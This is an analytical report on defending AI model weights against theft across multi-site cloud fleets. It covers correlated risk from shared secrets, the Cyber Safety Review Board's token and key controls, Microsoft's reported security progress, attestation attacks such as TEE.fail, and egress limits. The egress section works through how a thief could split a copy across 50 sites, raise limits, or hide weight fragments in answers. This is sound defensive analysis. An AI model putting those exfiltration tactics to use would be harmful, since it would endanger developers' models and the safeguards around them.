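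The first of these numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because multiplying 1% by itself 20 times gives the right answer only if the sites have nothing in common. A small mistake about independence can make the result far too low. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, guidance from the US nuclear regulator for its own risk analysts, includes an example with four backup generators at a plant with two reactors. Its figures imply that one generator fails roughly 3% of the time, so four independent failures would coincide less than once in a million. NRC's estimate for a shared cause disabling all four is 4.6 in a million, and before a recent correction it was 46 in a million.

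Each developer's own risk is 1% regardless of β, so a developer that looks only at its own model has little reason to ask what the cloud's sites share. Insurers and governments do have a reason to ask, as does the cloud company, which would have to answer to 20 customers at once.

Insurers have studied this kind of risk for years because their solvency depends on most customers not claiming at the same time. Lopez and Nkameni distinguish a standard situation, in which cloud interruptions hit policyholders more or less separately, from a stressed one, in which every policyholder who uses a particular cloud provider loses service together. They advise insurers to balance their customers among providers. If 300 policyholders are spread evenly over three clouds, one cloud's failure produces at most 100 claims, compared with up to 300 if they all use the same cloud.

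Spreading a model over several clouds protects the service against an outage but gives thieves more places to steal the weights. If each of three clouds has a 1% chance of a theft, a developer that uses only one faces a 1% risk, and a developer that uses all three faces about 3%.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains why insurers struggle to price the risk of a shared AI provider. It compares such a provider with a hurricane, which also causes many losses at once. A hurricane begins outside the insured businesses and its strength can be measured, but a security flaw in the software that serves a model could affect every company that uses the model, with no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity.

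### What a correlation leaves out

*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006), the best-known early work on the problem, distinguishes two levels at which failures can occur together. Failures among a single firm's computers affect whether the firm wants insurance, while failures among the firms an insurer covers affect the premium the insurer has to charge. An attack by an employee may disable many of a firm's systems but seldom affects other firms. A worm, a program that spreads by itself, can disable many systems in one firm and also spread to others. Mydoom, for example, infected an estimated million computers within five days.

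The same distinction applies to model weights. A developer can guard against misuse of its own master key, but it has to rely on the cloud company to prevent tampered updates to the software that all developers on that cloud share.

Böhme and Kataria describe the link between firms with a correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two risks have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion. They use it in a t-copula, a formula that joins the separate risks into one distribution. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, note that linear correlation has well-known pitfalls and list Böhme and Kataria's work among the papers that use it to impose an assumed dependence.

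One of these pitfalls appears with the 20 different models. At β = 0.1, the correlation between thefts at any two sites is about 0.1, and the cloud loses all 20 models about once in 1,000 years. In a second case, the shared cause occurs four times as often, in 0.4% of years, but each site has an even chance of surviving it. Each site also has a local risk of 0.8%. A site's total risk is still about 1%, and the correlation between any two sites is still about 0.1, but the cloud loses all 20 models only about once in 220 million years.

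An insurer who knew only the correlation could not tell these two clouds apart. The insurer would also need to know whether a stolen secret opens every site or only some of them, which depends on how the engineers built the system. The difference is much smaller for a single model on 20 sites, where the chance of at least one theft is 16.6% in the first cloud and 15.2% in the second.

Awiszus and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of risk. Idiosyncratic risks are a firm's own and independent of other firms' risks. Systematic risks come from a common weakness, such as the same software. Systemic risks arise when trouble passes from one firm to another or when people react to each other's decisions. The formula covers the first two kinds but omits the third, such as an intruder who uses credentials found at the Lisbon site to enter the next one. This hardly matters when every site holds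 the same model, because the intruder already has it from Lisbon, but if the sites hold different models, the formula would underestimate the chance of losing many of them.

### Thieves who choose their target

Thieves compare the effort and reward of each route, so the chance of an attack on a shared secret depends on what the secret opens, whereas a generator's chance of failing doesn't depend on the consequences. This is a serious objection to treating q as a fixed number.

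Suppose a group has the staff for one serious attempt a year. An attempt on a single site succeeds 5% of the time, and an attempt on the shared key service succeeds 2% of the time. The group's best choice depends on what the sites hold:

| What the 20 sites hold | Average gain from attacking one site | Average gain from attacking the key service | Better choice for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.05 models | 0.02 models | One site |
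| 20 different models | 0.05 models | 0.4 models | The key service |

The objection is therefore strongest for a cloud that hosts many developers. Where all the sites hold the same model, the group can get it by stealing the shared secret or by breaking into any one site, and may prefer whichever is easier. The shared secret could still attract the group because it might also give access to the developer's next model or let the group work remotely.

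Past cases suggest that capable groups look for shared secrets. When Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's network in 2021, it opened documents about identity systems. But the intruders at Fireworks AI seem to have exposed customers' weights while looking for access to resell, so a thief's plan does not always predict the loss.

Thieves also change targets in response to new defences. If the cloud company in the example cut the chance of success against its key service from 2% to 0.2%, an attempt there would yield 0.04 models on average. The group would turn to single sites, where it could expect 0.05. The company's average loss would fall from 0.4 models to 0.05, a large improvement but slightly smaller than the company might have calculated if it assumed the group would still attack the key service.

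A developer therefore can't estimate q for one design and reuse it for another that protects more with the same key. Awiszus and colleagues point to game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, as the way to study such behaviour. They add that its models usually rely on greatly simplified assumptions about how the parties are connected. The models can show the direction in which a thief's behaviour would change, but someone would still have to supply the thief's costs and chances of success.

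### Why past incidents do not give a value for q

The thefts at Microsoft, Codecov and Salesloft Drift show that intruders can steal shared secrets, but to estimate a yearly probability, researchers must also count the systems that were at risk and stayed safe. Suppose they found five such thefts in ten years. If 500 comparable fleets had existed throughout, the rate would be five thefts in 5,000 fleet-years, or 0.1% a year. With only 50 fleets, it would be 1%, or 2% if half of all thefts had gone unnoticed.

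Nobody has counted how many shared secrets have been stolen and how many have stayed safe. Governments don't investigate companies whose signing keys were never stolen, so the public record consists mostly of failures. It is also unclear which systems to count. An email provider, a testing script and a sales chat agent each held secrets that opened many customers' data, but none of them served model weights, and some owners guarded their secrets much better than others.

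The lack of a publicly confirmed theft of weights through a shared secret at the leading developers also leaves q uncertain. Suppose ten developers had each run a fleet for five years, making 50 fleet-years without a theft. Such a record would occur about 60% of the time if q were 1%, and about 5% of the time if q were 5.8%. To rule out a q of 1% with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 300 fleet-years without a theft, and they would have to be sure that no theft had gone unnoticed.

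Nuclear regulators have far better records and still struggle to estimate how often failures share a cause. The industry reports equipment failures to a common database, and reviewers examine them for shared causes. NRC found 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021. Only ten involved similar components at two reactors on the same site, and in three of those the whole group failed completely. NRC concluded that its analysts had been overestimating such failures by applying one reactor's figures to its neighbour. As an interim measure, it told them to multiply the shared-failure values by 0.1.

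Even that factor is a judgement, because NRC expects ten events to be too few for its usual statistical method. For some equipment, it recommends a factor of 0.2 or more. For example, strainers that filter cooling water can clog at both reactors when the same debris or ice reaches them. The strength of the link depends on the component, so an average over all components can mislead. An average over all stolen credentials could mislead for the same reason.

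Böhme and Kataria used data from honeynets, networks of decoy computers that record attacks, to make rough estimates of how attacks correlate within and across networks. Decoys can show how widely automated attacks spread, but they reveal less about a patient group trying to steal one well-guarded key.

The data also go out of date. Awiszus and colleagues warn that loss data are scarce and that threats change quickly, so an average over past years may not hold for the next one. Lopez and Nkameni mention the worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 as exceptions in a record with few catastrophes. They respond by building scenarios in which a provider's failure affects all its users. An insurer can use such a scenario to estimate how much it could lose, but not how often.

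A developer can do something similar by trying a range of values. NRC likewise tells its analysts to repeat their calculations with different assumptions. With the local risk kept at 0.2% per site, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be:

| Shared risk q | 1 site | 10 sites | 50 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 10.4% |
| 5% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 14.0% |
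| 10% | 10.2% | 11.8% | 18.6% |

At fifty sites, local causes account for most of the risk unless q exceeds about 9.5%, so a developer with that many sites should work on local security even if it is very unsure about q. At ten sites, the shared secret becomes the larger risk once q passes 2%, and nothing in the public record shows whether q is above or below 2% for a real fleet. The local risk is just as uncertain. If it were 0.02% per site instead of 0.2%, the shared secret would be the larger risk at fifty sites once q exceeded 1%.

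## Controls that limit what one stolen secret can reach

A developer can reduce what a thief gains from a shared secret even if it can't measure the chance of losing that secret. The Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed the major US cloud companies about their sign-in systems and recommended eight mechanisms, each already used by at least one of them. It judged that any of these would have helped prevent, narrow or detect the 2023 intrusion at Microsoft. All eight protect sign-ins, so a developer guarding model weights also needs other controls.

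### Checking that the provider issued a token

A provider can block forged tokens by recording every token it issues and checking incoming tokens against that record. After Operation Aurora, Google rebuilt its identity system to do this wherever it could. Suppose the provider's database lists only tokens 5001 and 5002, and a forger uses the stolen signing key to create token 5003. The signature is valid, but the mail server rejects the token because it isn't in the database.

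This check would have stopped Storm-0558 at Microsoft's mail system, because Microsoft ran both that system and the identity provider. It would not have protected other companies' sites with a "login with Microsoft" button, because those sites can't look tokens up in Microsoft's database. For the same reason, it would not have stopped the SolarWinds intruders from using forged tokens at outside cloud services.

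The lookup also has drawbacks. If the database fails, nobody can sign in, and an intruder who can write to it can register forgeries. In the NIST draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) conclude that no single design suits every organisation. They add that such systems were not meant for software that signs in without a person. This matters for model weights because most callers in a fleet that serves them are servers.

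Some providers put private data in their tokens as hidden markers. Checking these markers takes less work because it needs no lookup. The Board recommends them only as an early warning, since a forger can copy them.

Linkable tokens share an identifier in the logs with every other token from the same sign-in, so investigators who find a suspicious one can trace everything else accessed through that sign-in. In 2023, Storm-0558 exchanged forged tokens for access tokens, and the logs available to customers did not show which access tokens had come from which forged ones. Links would have made the group easier to track, but would not have prevented it from getting into the first mailbox.

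### Replacing keys without locking people out

Automatic rotation limits how long a stolen key works. The Board gives monthly replacement as an example. If Storm-0558 took Microsoft's key during its intrusion from April to August 2021, as Microsoft suspects, monthly rotation would have made the key useless by September, before the mail system began accepting consumer keys in 2022. But rotation does not help for long if the thief can return and steal the next key.

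Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys after an outage, and a simple timetable shows how rotation can cause one. Suppose every service updates its list of public keys once a day, and tokens last up to 90 minutes:

1. On Monday at 09:00 the identity provider publishes the new public key alongside the old one. It continues to sign with the old key.
2. On Tuesday at 09:00 every service has the new public key, so the provider starts signing with the new key.
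3. On Tuesday at 10:30 the last token signed with the old key expires, and the provider removes the old public key from the list.

If the provider starts signing with the new key at noon on Monday, a service that last updated its list at 08:00 that day will reject genuine tokens until Tuesday morning. If the provider removes the old key at step 2, some users who have just signed in will lose access. Software follows such a timetable more reliably than people do, but a bug could lock out every customer at once, so the Board wants companies to monitor the rotation system too.

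Google automated rotation where it could. It also shortened the period in which it accepts tokens that it does not record.

### Keys for one customer, tokens for one request

If Microsoft had used a separate signing key for each customer, Storm-0558 would have needed 22 keys to enter 22 organisations. Oracle gives each tenant its own key pair, and AWS gives each customer separate keys for its users and roles.

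AWS also avoids bearer tokens in this system. A customer's software derives a narrowly limited signing key from its secret and uses it to sign each request. Someone who intercepts a signed request for one file can at most repeat that request, because the signature is not valid for a request for another file.

AWS's design keeps one stolen key from opening every customer's account, but each customer still has to guard its own keys. The malware in the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks collected AWS keys from customers' pipelines, and a thief who has the key itself can sign new requests.

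Some systems give each pair of identity server and receiving service its own shared secret, so that stealing one secret exposes only that pair. Ten identity servers, each connected to the same 200 services, would need 2,000 secrets. Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally advise against this arrangement because it complicates rotation, is hard to expand and leaves more keys to protect.

Bound tokens give token-based systems some of the advantages of signed requests. The Board recommends a standard for them called Demonstrating Proof of Possession. Under it, Maria's laptop creates a key pair, and the identity provider ties her token to the public key. The laptop must sign with the private key each time it uses the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Binding might have stopped the intruders who stole Drift's tokens, if they couldn't also copy or use Drift's private key.

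Token binding would not have stopped Storm-0558, because a forger who holds the provider's signing key can write a token that names the forger's own public key. The Board acknowledges that stolen tokens were not the cause in 2023, but notes that some victims and investigators spent a long time looking for them. With bound tokens, they could have ruled out token theft sooner.

### One library for every service

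Microsoft used several libraries to check tokens, which made it harder to apply the same rules everywhere and slowed the repair of the 2023 flaw. The Board recommends one common library for all of a provider's services. If such a library had compared each key's label with the token's issuer, a consumer key would not have given access to enterprise mail. A library that also compared tenants might have prevented the Actor token flaw that Mollema found in 2025.

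The developers of the mail system used a shared Microsoft library in 2023 and wrongly assumed that it made the whole comparison. If every service relies on one library that lacks a check, every service lacks that check, though engineers can fix the problem in one place. An intruder who tampers with the library during its build could weaken every service that installs it.

### What a hardware security module leaves open

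A hardware security module signs tokens inside the device and never releases the key. If Microsoft had kept the 2016 key in one, a crash of the signing program should not have exposed it. Microsoft considers exposure through such a crash the most likely way the attackers got the key.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid would require these modules for US government systems where a breach would do the most harm. For systems in the middle category of harm, they would also allow security chips built into servers, or confidential computing, in which the processor shields part of its memory from the rest of the machine. They say confidential computing can be faster or cheaper, but warn that it has more points open to attack. The Board accepts that traditional modules may not be practical at the scale of some cloud services, and asks those services to isolate their keys another way.

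The module stops a thief from copying the key, but an intruder with permission to request signatures can still misuse it. Suppose an intruder controls the identity provider from 14:00 to 16:00. If the key is in an ordinary file, the intruder can copy it and keep forging tokens until services stop trusting the key. With the module, the forging ends at 16:00, but the intruder may already have tokens for thousands of users that expire a year later. Those tokens will keep working unless the receiving services set their own limit on a token's lifetime.

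The module can also help reveal the misuse. If it counted 10,000 signatures that afternoon and the provider's log shows only 9,400 tokens, staff have 600 signatures to explain. The count has to be stored where the intruder can't edit it.

Companies often need the same key in several places, to share work between machines or keep running when one fails. Each copy and backup is another target. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend encrypting backups with another key held in tamper-evident hardware.

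### The eight mechanisms in a weight-serving fleet

Most of the Board's mechanisms could protect the key management service that releases data keys to a fleet's servers. They offer less protection against an intruder who uses a real administrator's account or an approved server.

| Mechanism | What it could do for weights | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Recording issued tokens | Let the key service reject a forged server or administrator | Genuine sessions that an intruder has taken over |
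| Automatic rotation | Shorten the time in which a stolen credential can request data keys | Weights that the thief has already copied |
| Keys per customer | Keep one developer's key from opening another's models | The whole model, at any site whose key the thief can use |
| Bound tokens | Stop a server's token from working on the thief's own machine | Requests that the intruder makes from the server itself |
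| Common validation library | Apply the same checks at every site | Any flaw in the library, also at every site |
| Isolated key storage | Prevent copying of the master key | Decryption requests that the key policy allows |
| Linkable tokens | Show which sign-in led to each release of a data key | The release itself |
| Hidden markers | Expose some forged identities | Forgers who know the marker |

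### What Microsoft has changed

In January 2024, two months after announcing its Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft disclosed that the Russian intelligence service blamed for the SolarWinds campaign had gained access to Microsoft employees' mailboxes. The Board cited the intrusion as a sign that Microsoft had not yet made the necessary changes, and asked the company's chief executive to publish a plan with deadlines.

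Early in the work, in September 2024, Microsoft announced that hardware security modules now generated, stored and automatically rotated the signing keys for both its consumer and enterprise identity systems, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. Microsoft's April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, added that the consumer signing service had moved to confidential virtual machines, which keep their memory private. By the company's November 2025 report, about 95% of the machines that sign enterprise tokens had moved too.

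Microsoft also reported that its standard libraries now checked more than 94% of the enterprise tokens used inside the company. That figure counts tokens rather than interfaces, so it could stay high even if an old interface that handles few tokens didn't use those libraries. Mollema found the Actor token flaw in an older interface.

Microsoft is vaguer about two of the Board's other mechanisms. It described "high coverage for critical tokens" in the work on recording tokens, and said it had divided signing keys more finely for "many key types". A customer cannot tell from either statement how many organisations a single stolen key could still give access to.

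Microsoft's *Securing our future* (July 2026) reports that 98.7% of credentials that could cross from one environment to another have been isolated, up from about 94% in April 2025. Microsoft does not disclose what each of the rest can open, which matters more than how many there are. The company also removed 1.4 million unused applications and blocked 83% of its build pipelines from fetching packages from unapproved sources. This block could keep out a tampered package like LiteLLM 1.82.8, unless the approved source had already copied it.

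In April 2025, Microsoft said five of its 28 objectives were near completion and 11 showed significant progress, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three near completion and 12 with significant progress. These are the company's own assessments. Better evidence would come from the annual review the Board wanted, in which CISA would check which mechanisms each major provider used, publish the results and name any company that refused to answer.

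Between January 2025 and its November report, Microsoft published 53 cloud flaws that required no action from customers. The Board had complained that cloud companies often do not publish such flaws, so this is one change that outsiders can see for themselves.

### What became of the recommendations to government

The Board asked NIST to cover cloud sign-in systems better in its catalogue of security controls. NIST had added a control for identity providers in November 2023, four months before the Board finished its review. In June 2025 CISA brought together about 50 experts from government and companies including AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to discuss forged tokens, stored secrets and logs. An executive order that year kept an earlier instruction that NIST write guidelines on how cloud companies manage tokens and keys, according to Wiley Connect's *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance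 Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*.

The result was the draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid, which NIST published on 22 December 2025 and left open for comment until 30 January 2026. Fierce Network later described NIST as racing to adapt its standards as AI agents increase the number of software identities. Even a final version would be voluntary unless a government policy or a contract required it. The draft applies to federal systems and the cloud services they use, and covers tokens and keys, not model weights.

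### Approval by more than one person

Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that at least two people take part when staff handle valuable keys by hand. OpenAI applies a similar rule to storage that contains model weights.

Suppose ten engineers can approve access to the weights, and each engineer's account has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. If access requires one approval, the chance that an intruder can approve it that year is about 18%. If it requires two, the chance falls to 1.6%.

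The second figure depends on the accounts being independent. An intruder with the identity provider's signing key can forge tokens for any two engineers and approve the request as both. In LiteLLM's second compromise, seven months after the tampered uploads of March 2026, the attacker used two engineers' stolen tokens to get past a two-person rule. Approvals are safer if each engineer signs with a key on a separate hardware device and the system checks those signatures without relying on the identity provider.

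People can't approve every use of the weights, since servers in a large fleet restart at all hours. A developer can require human approval only for rarer actions, such as changing the key policy, accepting a new loader or exporting a copy of the model. Approval does not protect against a loader that an intruder altered during the build.

### Moving trust to the chip maker

For routine restarts, the key service can release the data key only to a server that passes attestation. Because the service can't inspect a remote server directly, it relies on a statement signed with a secret key in the server's processor, and on the manufacturer's certificate for that key. The developer no longer has to trust every administrator at the site, but does have to trust that the keys in the manufacturer's chips stay secret.

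A thief who extracts one of these attestation keys can make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one. The key service receives a statement with a valid signature saying that the approved loader is running, and sends the data key to the thief.

Researchers have extracted such keys more than once. *SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) describes a software attack on an earlier Intel design. Intel issued an update, and its attestation service began marking statements from processors without it as outdated. From then on, a developer could protect its secrets by refusing outdated machines.

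That remedy does not work against *TEE.fail*, an attack that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed in October 2025. The attack uses a device inside the server to observe traffic between the processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the parts cost less than $1,000, and that the attack extracted some attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. It exploits deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same memory location always produces the same encrypted text.

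Two attacks from a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, also captured data from memory, but worked only with an older type, DDR4. TEE.fail works with DDR5, the type used by the latest protected servers from Intel and AMD, according to SecurityWeek. It also undermines Nvidia's protection for AI chips, because the attestation of those chips relies on the processor beside them. With stolen keys, the researchers could run AI programs that appeared to be protected but were not.

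Intel and AMD both published advisories about TEE.fail, but neither plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Developers therefore have to keep the memory-bus interposers used in the attack out of their servers.

An intruder who works only over a network can't carry out this type of attack, because it requires physical access. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), which examined an earlier attack of this type, says that a cloud company's employees or an institution's IT administrators could carry it out. A state might recruit one of them, but for a group like Storm-0558, which entered Microsoft's mail from abroad, recruiting an insider would be slower and riskier than forging a token.

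The developer's key policy affects how much physical access a thief needs. If the policy accepts any genuine processor of the right type, a thief can buy one and work on it at home. If it accepts only machines on the developer's own list, the thief has to reach one of those, though in a fleet of 50 sites the thief can choose the one with the weakest guards.

Attestation also can't show that approved software is free of flaws. The NEAR AI attacker ran code inside the protected environment by exploiting the program that served the model. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by studying patterns in encrypted data.

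### Counting what leaves the fleet

An egress limit restricts how much data can leave a system in a given time. It suits model weights because they are large. A 32-byte data key would pass through almost any limit, and so would most stolen mail. If the 60,000 emails taken from the State Department averaged 75 kilobytes each, they would total 4.5 gigabytes and take an hour to send at 10 megabits a second.

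If a site can send no more than 10 megabits a second, a thief would need 9.3 days to copy a one-terabyte model from it, and the developer would have more than a week to notice. But if the stolen credential works at 50 sites, the thief can take a different fiftieth of the file from each. Each site then sends only 20 gigabytes and stays within its limit, and the thief has the whole model in 4.4 hours.

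| Sites used | Limit at each site | Data from each site | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 megabits a second | 1,000 GB | 9.3 days |
| 50 | 10 megabits a second | 20 GB | 4.4 hours |
| 50 | 0.2 megabits a second | 20 GB | 9.3 days |
| 1, after the thief raises the limit | 10,000 megabits a second | 1,000 GB | 13 minutes |

These times are for stealing an exact copy. Rounding the weights can halve the file size, and therefore each of the times, with some loss of quality.

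In the third row, dividing the limit among the sites restores the original delay, but each site could then send users far fewer answers. If an answer takes up four kilobytes, cutting a site's limit from 10 megabits a second to 0.2 reduces the number of answers it can send from about 312 a second to about six.

A developer can instead keep the higher limit at each site and add up the traffic across the fleet. Suppose a central counter subtracts the data expected from users' answers and raises an alarm when the remainder passes 20 gigabytes in a day. The thief who uses all 50 sites at full speed would trigger the alarm in a little over five minutes, after taking 2% of the model. No single site would have sent more than 0.4 gigabytes of the model, which might not stand out in that site's own traffic.

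A patient thief could send 19 gigabytes a day and finish in less than eight weeks. The counter therefore also has to keep a running total for as long as the weights are worth protecting. Staff would have to investigate the innocent errors that accumulate in that total. A thief might also hide pieces of the model in answers that look ordinary, so the developer has to compare the volume of answers with the number of requests.

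The count has to include the storage that holds the encrypted weights, and any backups, because a thief may steal from those without accessing any of the 50 sites. Network limits also don't prevent the physical theft of a disk.

The last row of the table shows the most serious problem. If the stolen credential belongs to an administrator who can change the limits, the thief can raise one and copy the model in 13 minutes. The thief might also be able to switch off the counter or alter its figures. The counter and the limits therefore need their own administrators, sign-in system and release pipeline, so that the credential that opens the sites can't change them.

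The separate system must also be able to act without help from the sites. It could give each site a small allowance of unexplained traffic, and the site's network equipment could stop sending when the allowance runs out. If the separate system failed, the sites would gradually stop sending, so a saboteur could shut down the service by attacking that system. A developer might accept that risk for its most dangerous models and choose a looser rule for the rest. The developer can check each system on its list of shared dependencies to see whether an intruder who controlled it could also raise the limit.
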